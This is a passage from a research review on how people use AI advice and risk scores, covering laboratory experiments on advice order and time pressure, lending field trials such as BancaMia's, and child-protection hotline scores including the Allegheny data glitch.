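| Advice first, timer | 0.72 | 39 | 56% |
| Judgement first, timer | 0.75 | 56 | 42% |

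Showing advice first saved 17 seconds per puzzle compared with asking for a judgement first, with or without the timer, and scores were not significantly different. With the timer, people who saw advice first earned about 1.1 points a minute, compared with 0.8 for people who judged first. A manager who cared only about the number of correct decisions would therefore show advice first, but a manager worried about particular mistakes might not, because the remaining errors are more often ones the AI made.

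People who saw advice first over-relied on it, following more than half of the AI's poor recommendations, but they still scored far higher than people without advice. The measure of over-reliance also counts accepting a second-best medicine, which participants might do knowingly to save time.

In a second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues assigned 316 people to work either with timers throughout or without any. People with timers were faster when the advice came first, but people without timers took about the same time in either order, as the veterinary radiologists did. People may use a score to save time mainly when they have a reason to hurry, as reviewers with a long queue usually do.

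Across these experiments, asking people to judge before seeing the AI's advice either left final accuracy about the same or improved it very slightly. An earlier experiment by Fogliato and others, with lay participants, also found no difference in performance between the two orders. Judging first mainly replaces some of the AI's errors with some of the person's own.

### More time and less time

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether extra time helps people reject wrong advice. They showed 47 Mechanical Turk workers ten facts about each student, along with an AI's prediction, and asked them to predict whether the student would pass a course. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. The researchers planted eight errors among 36 AI predictions by reversing ones the model had got right.

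Participants rejected 48% of the planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with only about 10% of the other predictions however long they had, so they seem to have used the extra time to catch mistakes rather than simply to disagree more often.

The estimate is imprecise because each of those percentages comes from only 94 decisions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points more rejections per extra second. Also, nobody did the task without advice at each time limit, so people with 10 seconds may have anchored on the prediction, or they may not have had time to read ten facts.

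A larger experiment, with 479 people, had less encouraging results. Rastogi and colleagues withheld three of the ten facts from the AI, so participants had information that it lacked. The AI was right in 60% of its predictions. The researchers divided these into two sets of equal size, high confidence and low confidence. Of the high-confidence predictions, 70% were right, so the figure for the low-confidence ones was 50%. Participants heard during training that the AI was 85% accurate.

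| Group | Time for low-confidence cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong with low confidence | Accuracy on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AI, same time for every case | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| AI, more time for low-confidence cases | 25 seconds | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| AI, more time and a label giving its confidence | 25 seconds | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Time pressure cannot explain most of the drop in accuracy, because people had the same 25 seconds with and without the AI. They were right on 61.8% of the cases in the third column without it and on 37.5% with it. The AI's predictions for these cases were no better than chance, so people should have given them no weight. But participants had good reason to rely on them, because they had been told that the AI was right 85% of the time. An analyst who knows only a model's overall accuracy could make the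 same mistake in the review band.

The extra 7.5 seconds raised accuracy on these cases by about one point. At the first experiment's estimated rate of roughly one point per second, the gain would have been seven or eight points. The planted errors may have been easier to notice, because the researchers had made them by reversing correct predictions.

Accuracy rose by another six points when a label also told people that the AI's confidence was low. The label seems to have mattered more than the extra time, but no group saw it without the extra time, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. Even with both, people scored 18 points below those who worked alone. People who got more time without an explanation also agreed less often with high-confidence predictions, perhaps because the pauses made the AI seem unreliable.

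Time pressure had the opposite effect in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment. People who saw advice first followed significantly more poor recommendations when they had a timer (p = 0.008). This fits the theoretical prediction that a head start does more harm when people settle for less evidence. In the first experiment, the rise from 51% to 56% could have been chance. But everyone in that experiment worked both with and without a timer, and people who had already worked with one stayed fast after it was removed, so the untimed blocks were a poor baseline.

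The timer also reduced decision time more than the advice did. Without AI, decision time fell from 63 seconds to 41 when the timer appeared, and the average score stayed the same. The advice saved 15 seconds without a timer and two with one, and even the 15-second saving could be due to chance because the group without AI was small. A company that introduces a risk score together with a new hourly target could therefore credit the risk score with time the target saved.

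In both experiments, some participants received advice before making a judgement on some cases, after making one on others, and not at all on the rest, in random order. In the second experiment, when no timer was running, these participants relied more on advice that came first than people who always saw it first, and responded to it faster. Hiding a score on some cases to measure its effect could therefore change how reviewers use it on the others.

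Over-reliance was also fairly stable within a session: people who followed more poor advice than others in the first half tended to do so in the second. Swaroop and colleagues report that these people were also faster, but the evidence is unclear. They give a correlation of −0.04 with a p-value of 0.0008, yet a correlation that small would not be significant among about 140 people. Until this discrepancy is resolved, speed alone is a weak reason to suspect a reviewer of over-relying on the score.

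### Online workers and professional reviewers

Most of these participants were online workers who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task and had little at stake. Lai and Tan paid five cents per review and two cents more for a correct answer. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited because they kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. A fraud analyst knows her work better, cares more about her mistakes and may have to explain them.

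Expertise changes what counts as over-reliance, because an experienced analyst who simply follows a good model ignores useful knowledge of her own. She is also better able to notice a wrong score. Laboratory figures therefore cannot be used to predict how often a fraud team will follow wrong advice.

The results from the veterinary radiologists give some support to the argument that stakes matter. When the AI flagged a finding that was not critical, 76% of the advice-first group's decisions agreed with it, compared with 65% in the judgement-first group. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. Radiologists may have looked more carefully when a mistake could endanger the animal. But Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their main results, and they used old X-rays, so no animal's treatment depended on the answers.

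The lack of feedback is a less serious objection, since fraud analysts often learn the truth late or never. Feedback also made estimates worse when Green and Chen showed participants the true outcome after every case. After seeing the first outcome, participants answered 0% about twice as often for defendants and almost three times as often for borrowers. They seem to have started guessing what would happen instead of estimating how likely it was. Analysts who only approve or reject payments might use feedback better.

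Professionals still make some of the same errors. On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who saw the AI's advice first were right 62% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 66% for those who made their own judgement first. When the AI was right, the advice-first group was right 96% of the time and the judgement-first group 94%. These differences could be due to chance, but they are in the same direction as those among online workers. Radiologists reading mammograms have also made more mistakes when researchers gave them wrong AI advice.

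Professionals can also rely on advice too little. The radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice kept almost all of their diagnoses, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Green and Chen cite studies of American courts in which judges often overrode risk scores that supported releasing a defendant. In Kentucky and Virginia, judges relied on the scores less over time.

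## Field experiments in lending

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) tested a risk score at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small unsecured loans to small businesses. A wrong decision there can cost the bank its money and staff part of their bonus, whereas laboratory participants lose a few cents when they follow a bad score. The score slowed the bank's credit committees, but they also passed fewer applications on to someone else.

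### The BancaMia trial

In 2010, BancaMia's loan officers gathered most of their evidence in person. To estimate a restaurant's sales, an officer might count the tables it served at lunchtime and multiply by the average price of a meal. She then presented the application to a committee made up of herself, her branch manager and one or two credit specialists. The committee could approve the loan, usually for a different amount, or reject it. If the members could not decide, they sent the officer to collect more information or referred the application to a regional manager.

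Officers brought forward only applications they expected to succeed, so committees rarely rejected one. Without the score, committees rejected one of the 298 applications they decided. They mainly had to choose how much to lend, which makes their job quite different from a fraud analyst's.

A consulting firm built the risk score from past applications and repayments. The model used facts such as the borrower's age and record of late payments, along with the officer's own impressions, such as how well organised the business seemed. All of this was already in the file, so the score could only summarise evidence the committee had. (Some files also held a score from a private credit bureau, so the group without a score lacked only BancaMia's own.)

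The trial covered 1,422 applications at eight branches over four months. A research assistant sat in on the meetings. As each discussion began, the assistant randomly assigned the application to one of three groups, told the committee which one, and started timing.

| | No score | Score from the start | Score after an interim decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 335 | 563 | 524 |
| Average time (minutes) | 4.68 | 5.13 | 5.43 |
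| Committee approved or rejected the loan | 89.0% | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Issued loans in default after 12 months | 9.5% | 8.8% | 8.9% |

Paravisini and Schoar estimate that committees with a score took 0.76 minutes (16.2%) longer, after controlling for the loan's size and length, the borrower's risk and the date. This figure combines both groups that received a score, one of which had to make two decisions. For committees that saw the score from the start, the estimate is 0.62 minutes (13%). The raw difference for that group, 0.45 minutes, could be chance (p = 0.16), so the slowdown from simply showing a score is less certain than the combined slowdown.

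The score mostly lengthened reviews that were already long, rather than adding to every case the few seconds that reading one more number should take. It added 0.18 minutes at the 25th percentile of review times, which was not significant, 0.43 at the median and 0.66 at the 75th percentile. Reviews also seemed to lengthen most for larger loans, the ones on which committees without a score most often failed to decide. However, a formal test of whether the effect grew with loan size found nothing significant.

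A score might slow people down by showing them where to look. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that loan officers use striking facts in an application as red flags to decide where to gather more information of the kind a model cannot easily use. A committee surprised by a high risk score could likewise deliberate more, going back to the officer's notes for such information.

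### Longer reviews and lower staff costs

Without a score, committees left 11% of applications undecided. The score cut this by 4.6 percentage points. Escalations fell by 2.3 points, from 4.8% of applications, and requests for more information fell by 1.7 points, from 6.3%, although the evidence for the fall in requests is weaker. The score had no measurable effect on whether BancaMia eventually issued a loan. With the score, committees made some decisions at the first meeting that they would otherwise have made at a second meeting or left to regional managers.

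The bank had no precise figures for what this work cost, but an example with invented times shows how the savings could outweigh the longer reviews. The example covers 1,000 applications, with everyone's time converted into loan-officer hours. A regional manager's hour counts as six because managers' basic pay was four to eight times a loan officer's. For simplicity, everyone on the committee is counted as a loan officer.

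With the score, three committee members each spend 760 more minutes on the applications, a total of 38 extra hours. Committees escalate 23 fewer applications. If each would have taken a manager 15 minutes, the bank saves 5.75 manager hours, worth 34.5 loan-officer hours. Committees also send officers on 17 fewer visits, which saves 34 hours at two hours a visit, plus about four hours of second meetings. The total savings are about 73 hours, compared with the 38 extra hours committee members spend.

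If the escalations and visits took half as long, the bank would only break even. The result therefore depends on times that nobody recorded. Still, someone who measured only the minutes per committee review would have concluded that the score made the bank less efficient, which may well be wrong. (The fraud analysts' published times already included a charge for each escalation, so they are not directly comparable with BancaMia's.)

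### The score that arrived late

Paravisini and Schoar used the late-score group to test whether committees needed the information in the score. Committees in this group knew from the start that they would see a score, but they first discussed the application without it and recorded an interim decision. They then saw the score and could change their decision. If the score helped only by providing information, these committees should have reached a decision no more often than the no-score group before seeing it.

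In the adjusted estimates, reviewers' decision rate rose by 3.9 percentage points at the interim stage and 5.2 at the final one, so about 75% of the gain came before they saw the risk score. The published counts cover 523 of the applications.

| Interim decision | Applications | After seeing the score |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 483 | 482 approved, 1 escalated |
| Reject | 8 | 8 rejected |
| Collect more information | 20 | 20 still needed more information |
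| Escalate to the regional manager | 12 | 7 approved, 5 escalated |

Committees changed only eight of their interim decisions after seeing the score. At the interim stage they had already approved or rejected 93.9% of applications, slightly more than the 93.1% in the group that saw the score from the start. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that scores mainly gave committees an incentive to use what they already knew.

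The researchers do not claim to know which incentive mattered. Nobody's pay depended on the score. An officer might have hesitated to exaggerate a friend's ability to repay if her branch manager was about to see a score that didn't support her claim, which would improve the evidence being discussed. A committee might also have been more willing to approve a difficult loan because it could point to the score if the borrower later defaulted, though this would mostly protect the committee.

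### How strong is the case for an incentive?

The estimate that 75% of the gain came before the score is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for that earlier gain runs from about 0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, while the gain after the score was about 1.4 points. If the later gain is held fixed, that share could range from about 10% to 85%.

The interim decision was also provisional. A committee without a score made a final decision, but a late-score committee could approve a doubtful loan and reconsider a minute later. That could raise the number of interim decisions without anyone working harder. Committees rarely reconsidered, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because people tend to keep decisions they have already recorded, as the veterinary radiologists in the laboratory did. A group that made an interim decision with no score to follow would have separated the two explanations,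 but the trial had none.

Committee members may also have tried harder on some applications because of the study. They had attended a workshop explaining that the researchers wanted to learn how useful the score was, and they knew which applications would get one. The research assistant was present for all three groups, so the assistant's presence alone cannot explain the difference between them.

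Two other findings suggest that the information in the score mattered more than Paravisini and Schoar's conclusion implies. Once committees in the late-score group saw the score, they approved seven of the 12 applications (58%) they had meant to escalate. If showing the score from the start had the same effect on applications that committees would otherwise escalate, that alone could account for a fall as large as the 48% in the whole trial. The numbers are tiny, but information was most likely to help in these cases, because the committee had just admitted that it could not decide.

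The no-score group also improved during the trial. In the first month, committees with a score were eight percentage points more likely to reach a decision. By the third month the gap had disappeared, because committees were deciding more of the applications that came without a score. The incentive created by expecting a score cannot explain this, since committees knew these applications would not get one. Paravisini and Schoar think the members had learned to work out the score from the file. If so, they had learned something useful from the scores about how to weigh the evidence, which is an effect of information. The members might equally have learned that the score usually matched their judgement, and so become more willing to trust themselves.

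The late-score group provides good evidence that committees could settle most applications without seeing the score, but weaker evidence about why they did so more often when they expected one. The timing data do not explain this, because the researchers recorded only the total time for each application and could not divide it between the interim and final decisions. The counts above also do not show whether committees changed the size of a loan after seeing the score. The average loan size hardly changed, but increases for some borrowers could have offset cuts for others.

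### The lower default rate comes from another comparison

The randomised experiment's adjusted estimate is that scores reduced defaults by 1.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 2.3, so the experiment did not show that scores led to better loans. Committees seemed to apply what they learned to applications without a score, so Paravisini and Schoar also compared whole branches. They matched the eight pilot branches with eight similar ones and compared how their loans changed during the pilot.

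In that comparison, the share of loans that defaulted fell by 1.2 percentage points in the pilot branches, against a base of 9.5%. Money collected per dollar lent rose by about 1.5 cents. Both results are significant only at the 10% level. The number of loans and the total amount lent did not change significantly, so the branches had not reduced defaults simply by lending less. *The Impact of Credit Scores on Lending in Colombia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports the fall in defaults next to the committee results, and readers could easily mistake it for a result of the same experiment.

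The branch comparison supports a weaker conclusion. The researchers, rather than BancaMia, chose the pilot branches, so the selection is less likely to have favored branches that were already improving. But they did not choose them at random, and 16 branches is a small sample. The pilot also brought a training workshop and an outside observer to each branch, either of which could have made committees more careful.

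The trial may also have been too small to account for the lower default rate. Branches in the comparison issued about 35 loans a week on average. At that rate, eight branches would issue about 4,700 loans in four months, more than three times the number of applications in the trial. If every branch took part for the whole period, many of the loans counted in the default rate were never part of the trial. The pilot would then have had to improve decisions on those loans too, or reduce the default rate on loans with scores by much more than 1.2 points.

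According to J-PAL, BancaMia was satisfied enough to keep the process. Nothing in the results suggests that committees followed the score at the expense of other evidence. They took longer, decided harder cases and, as far as anyone could tell, made loans that performed at least as well. But Paravisini and Schoar did not separately analyze the cases in which the score was misleading, so committees could still have anchored on it in some of them.

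### When loan officers overrule a model

In later lending studies, the lenders already had a model, and the researchers instead examined whether people improved on its recommendations. The main results concern defaults, profits and credit risk, and include little about speed.

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a two-stage experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information the human evaluators had, whether the evaluators worked with the machine, and whether its predictions came with explanations. Evaluators who had only a large amount of information, or only explanations, did not improve on the machine's performance. When they had both, the default rate was significantly lower than with the machine alone.

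Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators reconsider the case. An unfamiliar feature in the explanation could lead an evaluator to connect it with something she had overlooked in the file, and so notice the machine's mistake. Gender gaps also narrowed. Their abstract gives no profit figures or decision times, so readers cannot weigh the lower default rate against the extra reading time.

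*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) looks more closely at overrides in another loan experiment, which varied whether evaluators could see the main signals behind the algorithm's recommendation. In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that evaluators improved results by correcting it in a fairly small number of cases. Seeing the signals made their overrides more accurate but not much more frequent.

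Most of the useful overrides came when the algorithm's signals seemed inconsistent with each other or with the case. The choice of which cases to override matters a lot. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model is right on 900 of 1,000 applications and evaluators override it on 50.

If reviewers choose the 50 applications to override at random, they correct five errors and introduce 45, and accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. If they choose applications on which the model is wrong 70% of the time, they correct 35 errors and introduce 15, and accuracy rises to 92%. The override rate is 5% in both cases. If reviewers in the second case then override another 150 applications at random, accuracy drops to about 79%, which fits Lu's report that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

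When both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides help on average only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases reviewers choose to override. This condition is hard to meet when the model is accurate, but easier to meet in a review band.

Lu says that having people work with the algorithm reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing approvals of borrowers who later defaulted. An ordinary lender would struggle to check this, because rejected loans, like rejected payments, produce no outcome. The reason for the improvement is also uncertain, because the researchers controlled who saw the signals but not when evaluators overrode the algorithm. The overrides may have been better in contradictory cases because evaluators noticed the contradiction, or because the algorithm's mistakes in those cases were easier to see for other reasons.

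### What people know that the model does not

Business suppliers often let customers pay later, which makes them lenders. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 such lenders on the credit platform Credit2B. The platform's model assigned each customer a risk score and a recommended credit limit. Half the lenders, chosen at random, also got a slider for adjusting the recommendation and an invitation to use their expertise and private information. Both groups saw the score, so the experiment tested the effect of making overrides easier.

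Lenders with the slider deviated 18% more from the model's recommended limits than the control group did. Their customers' later payments and credit scores also improved more. But the extra improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence, about which the model had very little information.

When several lenders were competing for a customer, the slider led to worse credit risk but a larger increase in future orders. Lenders may have knowingly accepted more risk to gain business. If researchers had counted only late payments, which the model predicts, they would have classed these overrides as mistakes, even though lenders also care about sales. (Costello and her colleagues disclose that she sits on the platform's advisory board.) The results cover credit and sales, but not how long lenders took to use the slider.

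*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a Chinese company whose loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officer typically spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who prepared the application. This is longer than a typical fraud-queue review, and the officer can use it to learn information the model lacks. The paper has no comparison group without AI, so it cannot show whether the recommendation saves time.

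The sample contains 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, officers lent more than the AI recommended, at a lower interest rate and for a longer term. The company earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 if it had followed the AI's recommendations. But the officers' changes reduced the value of about 43% of the loans.

The average gain is a poor measure of the officers' judgement. They approved 27% more credit than the AI recommended but earned only 9% more profit. Serious defaults were very rare, so lending more would usually increase profit even if the officer knew nothing special about the borrower. To estimate the gain, Chen and colleagues assume that borrowers would have been equally likely to default on the AI's terms and would have borrowed in proportion to its lower limits. They also assume that the company would have lent the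 money from any loan the AI would have refused to someone else at the average rate.

The differences between loans are more informative because those assumptions apply to all of them. Officers added more value when their notes recorded facts such as family support or the explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or asked for data that the AI had already processed. They also did worse at the busiest times of day and on working days around national holidays, which Chen and colleagues attribute to mental fatigue.

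In July 2024 the company began to include the quality of past loans in officers' evaluations. Afterwards, the information in officers' notes added more value and personal ties did less harm, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more harm. The sample leaves out applications that the AI approved and an officer rejected. The company says these were rare, but without them the analysis cannot show whether officers were good at spotting bad loans the AI had missed.

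### A timed test with loan specialists

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) measured speed, although in an online experiment with no real loans at stake. They asked 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or deny past applications with known outcomes. Each specialist judged ten applications in each of five displays, in random order, so practice should not favour any display.

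Specialists were right 68% of the time without AI and 70% when they saw its estimate of the chance of repayment, a difference that could be due to chance. When the display showed only whether the estimate was above or below 50%, they were right 74% of the time. They also took 42.6 seconds per application, about three seconds (7%) less than when they saw the full estimate (p = 0.04). Dreyfuss and Hoong caution that they did not design the study to detect differences in time.

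The simpler display helped even though it contains less information than the percentage. The specialists' estimates show that they gave too little weight to the percentage and too much to their own reading of the application. A plain yes or no seems to have pushed them towards the AI's answer. This improved their decisions because the AI had all the information they had, and following it every time would have made them right in 82% of cases. Displays that used a cut-off of 30% or 70% instead did not help, and specialists using them were right in only 69% and 67% of cases, respectively.

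Showing officers only a yes or no from the model could do harm at a lender like the Chinese company, where officers add the most value when they learn something in the meeting that the model did not include.

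## Field evidence from child-protection hotlines

American child-protection agencies use risk scores to help decide which families to investigate. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, hotline workers decide whether to send an investigator, and agencies investigate about half of the reports. A missed case can leave a child in danger, while a needless investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for the family.

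Several counties show workers a score from 1 to 20 beside the file. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced one in August 2016. The aims include reducing intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely and using data more consistently, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

These scores differ from a fraud score in two ways. Software does not decide any reports by itself, so workers see the whole range of scores and not just a review band. The scores also cover only part of the evidence, because they draw on past records about the family, and Colorado's leave out the new allegation. A family with a long history can score 20 when the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse, so a worker can be right to override a score even if it is accurate as a forecast.

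### The Allegheny glitch

Allegheny's tool uses one model to estimate the chance that the authorities will place a child outside the home, and a second to estimate the chance of another report about the child. Workers see the highest score that either model gives to any child in the report. A placement score of 18 or more also triggers a flag, and workers then need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

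For more than two years, some of these scores were wrong because database queries that fed the models sometimes returned zeros by mistake. A parent with several earlier reports could therefore appear to have none. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that workers did not know about it. Most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, and the wrong ones tended to be too low.

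*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw up to December 2017 with scores recalculated from corrected data. It excluded reports that the law required workers to investigate.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Flag displayed | 66% |
| Flag displayed, but the correct score would not have triggered it | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
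| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |
| Correct score would trigger a flag, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score would trigger a flag, after the tool | 71% |

Among reports displayed at 11 to 15, workers investigated those whose score was too low at about twice the rate of the others. Had they followed the score alone, the rates would have been the same. Later service decisions also supported these choices. Among investigated families in this range, the agency went on to provide services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and to 15% of the others.

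These figures show that workers used other evidence, but they could still have anchored on the score. Detecting anchoring requires cases with the same correct score but different displayed scores. Suppose the glitch makes some families who should score 19 appear as an 8. If workers investigate them less often than otherwise similar families correctly shown as a 19, the displayed score caused the difference. The glitch created such comparisons in real work, where researchers could not ethically plant wrong scores as they do in laboratories.

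De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated reports that should have had a flag at about the same rate whatever score appeared, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. Workers do not seem to have treated a low score as a reason to ignore other signs of danger.

The evidence about scores that were too high is less reassuring. Workers investigated 57% of the wrongly flagged reports, only nine points below the rate for all flagged reports, and nobody knows what share they would have investigated without the flag. Below the highest scores, they did not clearly discount scores that were too high. In a longer paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used regression analysis and found a slight tendency towards automation bias in flagged cases. The approval rule alone might cause this, because it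 makes overriding a flag more work than following it.

### What the glitch cannot rule out

The glitch mostly erased histories, so it lowered the scores of families with a lot on file rather than those of a random set of families. Workers could still open the correct records, and they may have investigated these families because of what they read there, without noticing that the score was wrong. These families may also have faced more serious new allegations. Either would raise the investigation rate for families whose scores were too low, which could hide some anchoring on the score.

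The table contains a hint that this happened. Among families whose correct score warranted a flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the tool was introduced, yet the displayed score seemed to make no difference. The rise may have come from something else introduced with the tool, such as staff training or a new habit of checking histories. Or the displayed scores may have mattered, but the longer histories of the families with lowered scores hid the effect.

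The recalculated scores are also imperfect because they used the latest version of each record, and some records had changed after the call, for instance when a different adult became the suspected perpetrator. If investigations led to such changes, the changes could have raised some families' recalculated scores and made workers look better at spotting underestimates than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected scores much less than the mistaken zeros did.

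The glitch's errors were also fairly easy to resist, because the file still contained the correct information. Fraud analysts often lack such information, so they could do worse than Allegheny's workers when the score is wrong, even if they are no more prone to anchoring.

### Experienced and newer workers

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that Allegheny's workers had learned to make these decisions without a score, unlike staff who joined later. Cheng and Chouldechova examined whether this mattered by comparing senior workers, who had each handled at least 300 reports before Allegheny introduced the tool and 300 afterwards, with junior workers, who started after that.

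Junior workers' decisions tracked the score more closely than those of senior workers, who investigated more families even among reports with the same score and similar characteristics. However, Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected how well workers compensated for the glitch. If junior workers had anchored more on the score, they should have followed wrong scores more often.

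Newer workers' closer tracking of the score may therefore be harmless, although there may have been too few badly wrong scores to reveal a difference between them and senior workers. A senior worker who investigates most families, including low-scoring ones, will track the score less closely whether or not she reads the file more carefully. In an agency with high staff turnover, decisions could still drift towards the score over several years, even if no worker changes her habits.

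### A trial in which harm fell but workers did not follow the score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five workers met on weekday mornings, discussed each report and had to agree on what to do. The researchers randomly assigned each household to have a score available or not, and the household kept that assignment if someone reported it again. When a score was available, workers recorded it in their notes at least 73% of the time.

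The score predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. The predicted chance is below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The teams already had access to almost all the information used to calculate the score, so it mainly summarised the family's history.

Showing teams the score did not change the overall investigation rate, which was about 30%. Rates were similar with and without the score across the whole range of scores, including for high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills suggest that the new allegation often determines the decision, and that many high-scoring families had already been investigated recently.

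Among children with below-median scores, the clearest change was in how often teams investigated Black children. Teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children when they couldn't see the score, but the rates were similar when they could. The trial included only 170 Black children, however, and some of the groups in this comparison may have contained as few as 23 children.

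Later harm fell even though teams did not follow the score. Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records and combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment into one index. Children in the score group did 0.05 standard deviations better on this index (p = 0.046). They also had 21% fewer injury-related admissions, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17 (95% confidence interval from 43% fewer to 2% more).

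The evidence is weaker than the 21% figure suggests. All six measures fell, but none of the falls was significant at the 5% level. The researchers chose the measures before they received the hospital records, but not the index that combines them. They also report a 60% fall in the share of children in the worst 1% on the index, but they did not plan that test in advance, and it concerns only about 47 children. New reports and removals from home did not change significantly.

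The improvement seems to have come from better choices among families with similar scores. Children whom teams decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than the equivalent children in the control group, although this difference is significant only at the 10% level. When teams had the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. Teams with the score also mentioned family structure and the timing of events slightly more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score made the family's history easier to take in, so teams could concentrate on what had changed.

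Decisions did not move towards the score, so there was no sign of anchoring. Seeing the score still seems to have mattered. The tool failed to display a score for 11% of the children in the score group, and their later harm resembled the control group's. This subgroup included only about 250 children, too few for a firm conclusion.

### Northampton and Douglas counties

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County in which decisions did move towards the score. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months and looked at a later stage than the hotline, when supervisors decide which investigations need closer scrutiny. Some supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records.

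With the score, more of the highest-risk children went into foster care or received services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The placements themselves could explain some of that fall, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the report. A forecast of long-term risk may be more useful for deciding how closely to supervise a case than for deciding whether a new allegation justifies a visit. That could explain why the score changed decisions here but not in Colorado.

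The two trials have different authors and took place in different counties, though Grimon and Mills thank Baron for his comments. Rhema Vaithianathan and her colleagues in Auckland developed the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial, after similar ones for Allegheny County and for Douglas County, also in Colorado. Results from these three counties may therefore partly reflect how one team designs a score and introduces it to staff. Baron and colleagues do not name the developer of Northampton's tool in their abstract.

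Douglas County began a year-long randomised trial in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid* page. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of team discussions about 207 reports from that trial, some with a score and some without. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool put too much weight on history or lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which workers changed a decision because of a high score.

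Fraud analysts, who work in the review band, mostly see the kind of middling scores that workers in Douglas County ignored.

### Effects that fade with use

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, teams that met in the morning could see the score and teams that met in the afternoon could not.

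Haim and Vaithianathan report that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk families and had no effect on higher-risk ones. It also moved some families from formal investigation to a less intrusive assessment. They estimate that teams using the tool investigated low-risk families about nine percentage points less often with the most controls, and 14 points less often without controls. The effects largely faded after the first months, although teams consulted the tool more often over time.

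The evidence for these effects is weak. The county did not assign reports to sessions at random, and after the tool was introduced, morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%. Haim and Vaithianathan present their study as a comparison of the gap between sessions before and after the tool's introduction, which could address this problem. But they also say that unreliable timestamps made this method impossible, because they could not separate morning from afternoon sessions throughout the period. They are also inconsistent about the direction of the effect, and say at one point that the tool increased investigations of low-risk families.

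The tool's display allowed another test for anchoring, like the red flags in the experiment with veterinary radiologists. Its colour changed at four cut-offs, although families just above and just below each one had nearly the same risk. If teams anchored on the colour, they would investigate more families just above each cut-off than just below it. They did so only at the cut-off where orange turned to red. At the lowest cut-off they investigated fewer families just above it, and at the other two there was no difference.

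Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers may have learned from the score or started to disregard it, or that its predictions may have become less accurate. If workers learned from it, the fading would be misleading. Staff signed up for sessions according to their own schedules, so someone who learned from the score in the morning could use that knowledge in the afternoon. The gap between sessions would then shrink even if the tool had permanently changed how everyone made decisions. BancaMia's committees also seemed to apply what they had learned from scores to applications without one.

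The effects of showing a score can last. In Allegheny, the rise in investigations of families whose correct score warranted a flag lasted through the 17 months that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. Workers needed approval to override a flag, which may have kept the score influential after its novelty wore off. In Grimon and Mills's trial, harm fell by similar amounts for children who entered in each of the first three quarters. They found no effect for children who entered in the last quarter, but those children had the shortest follow-up.

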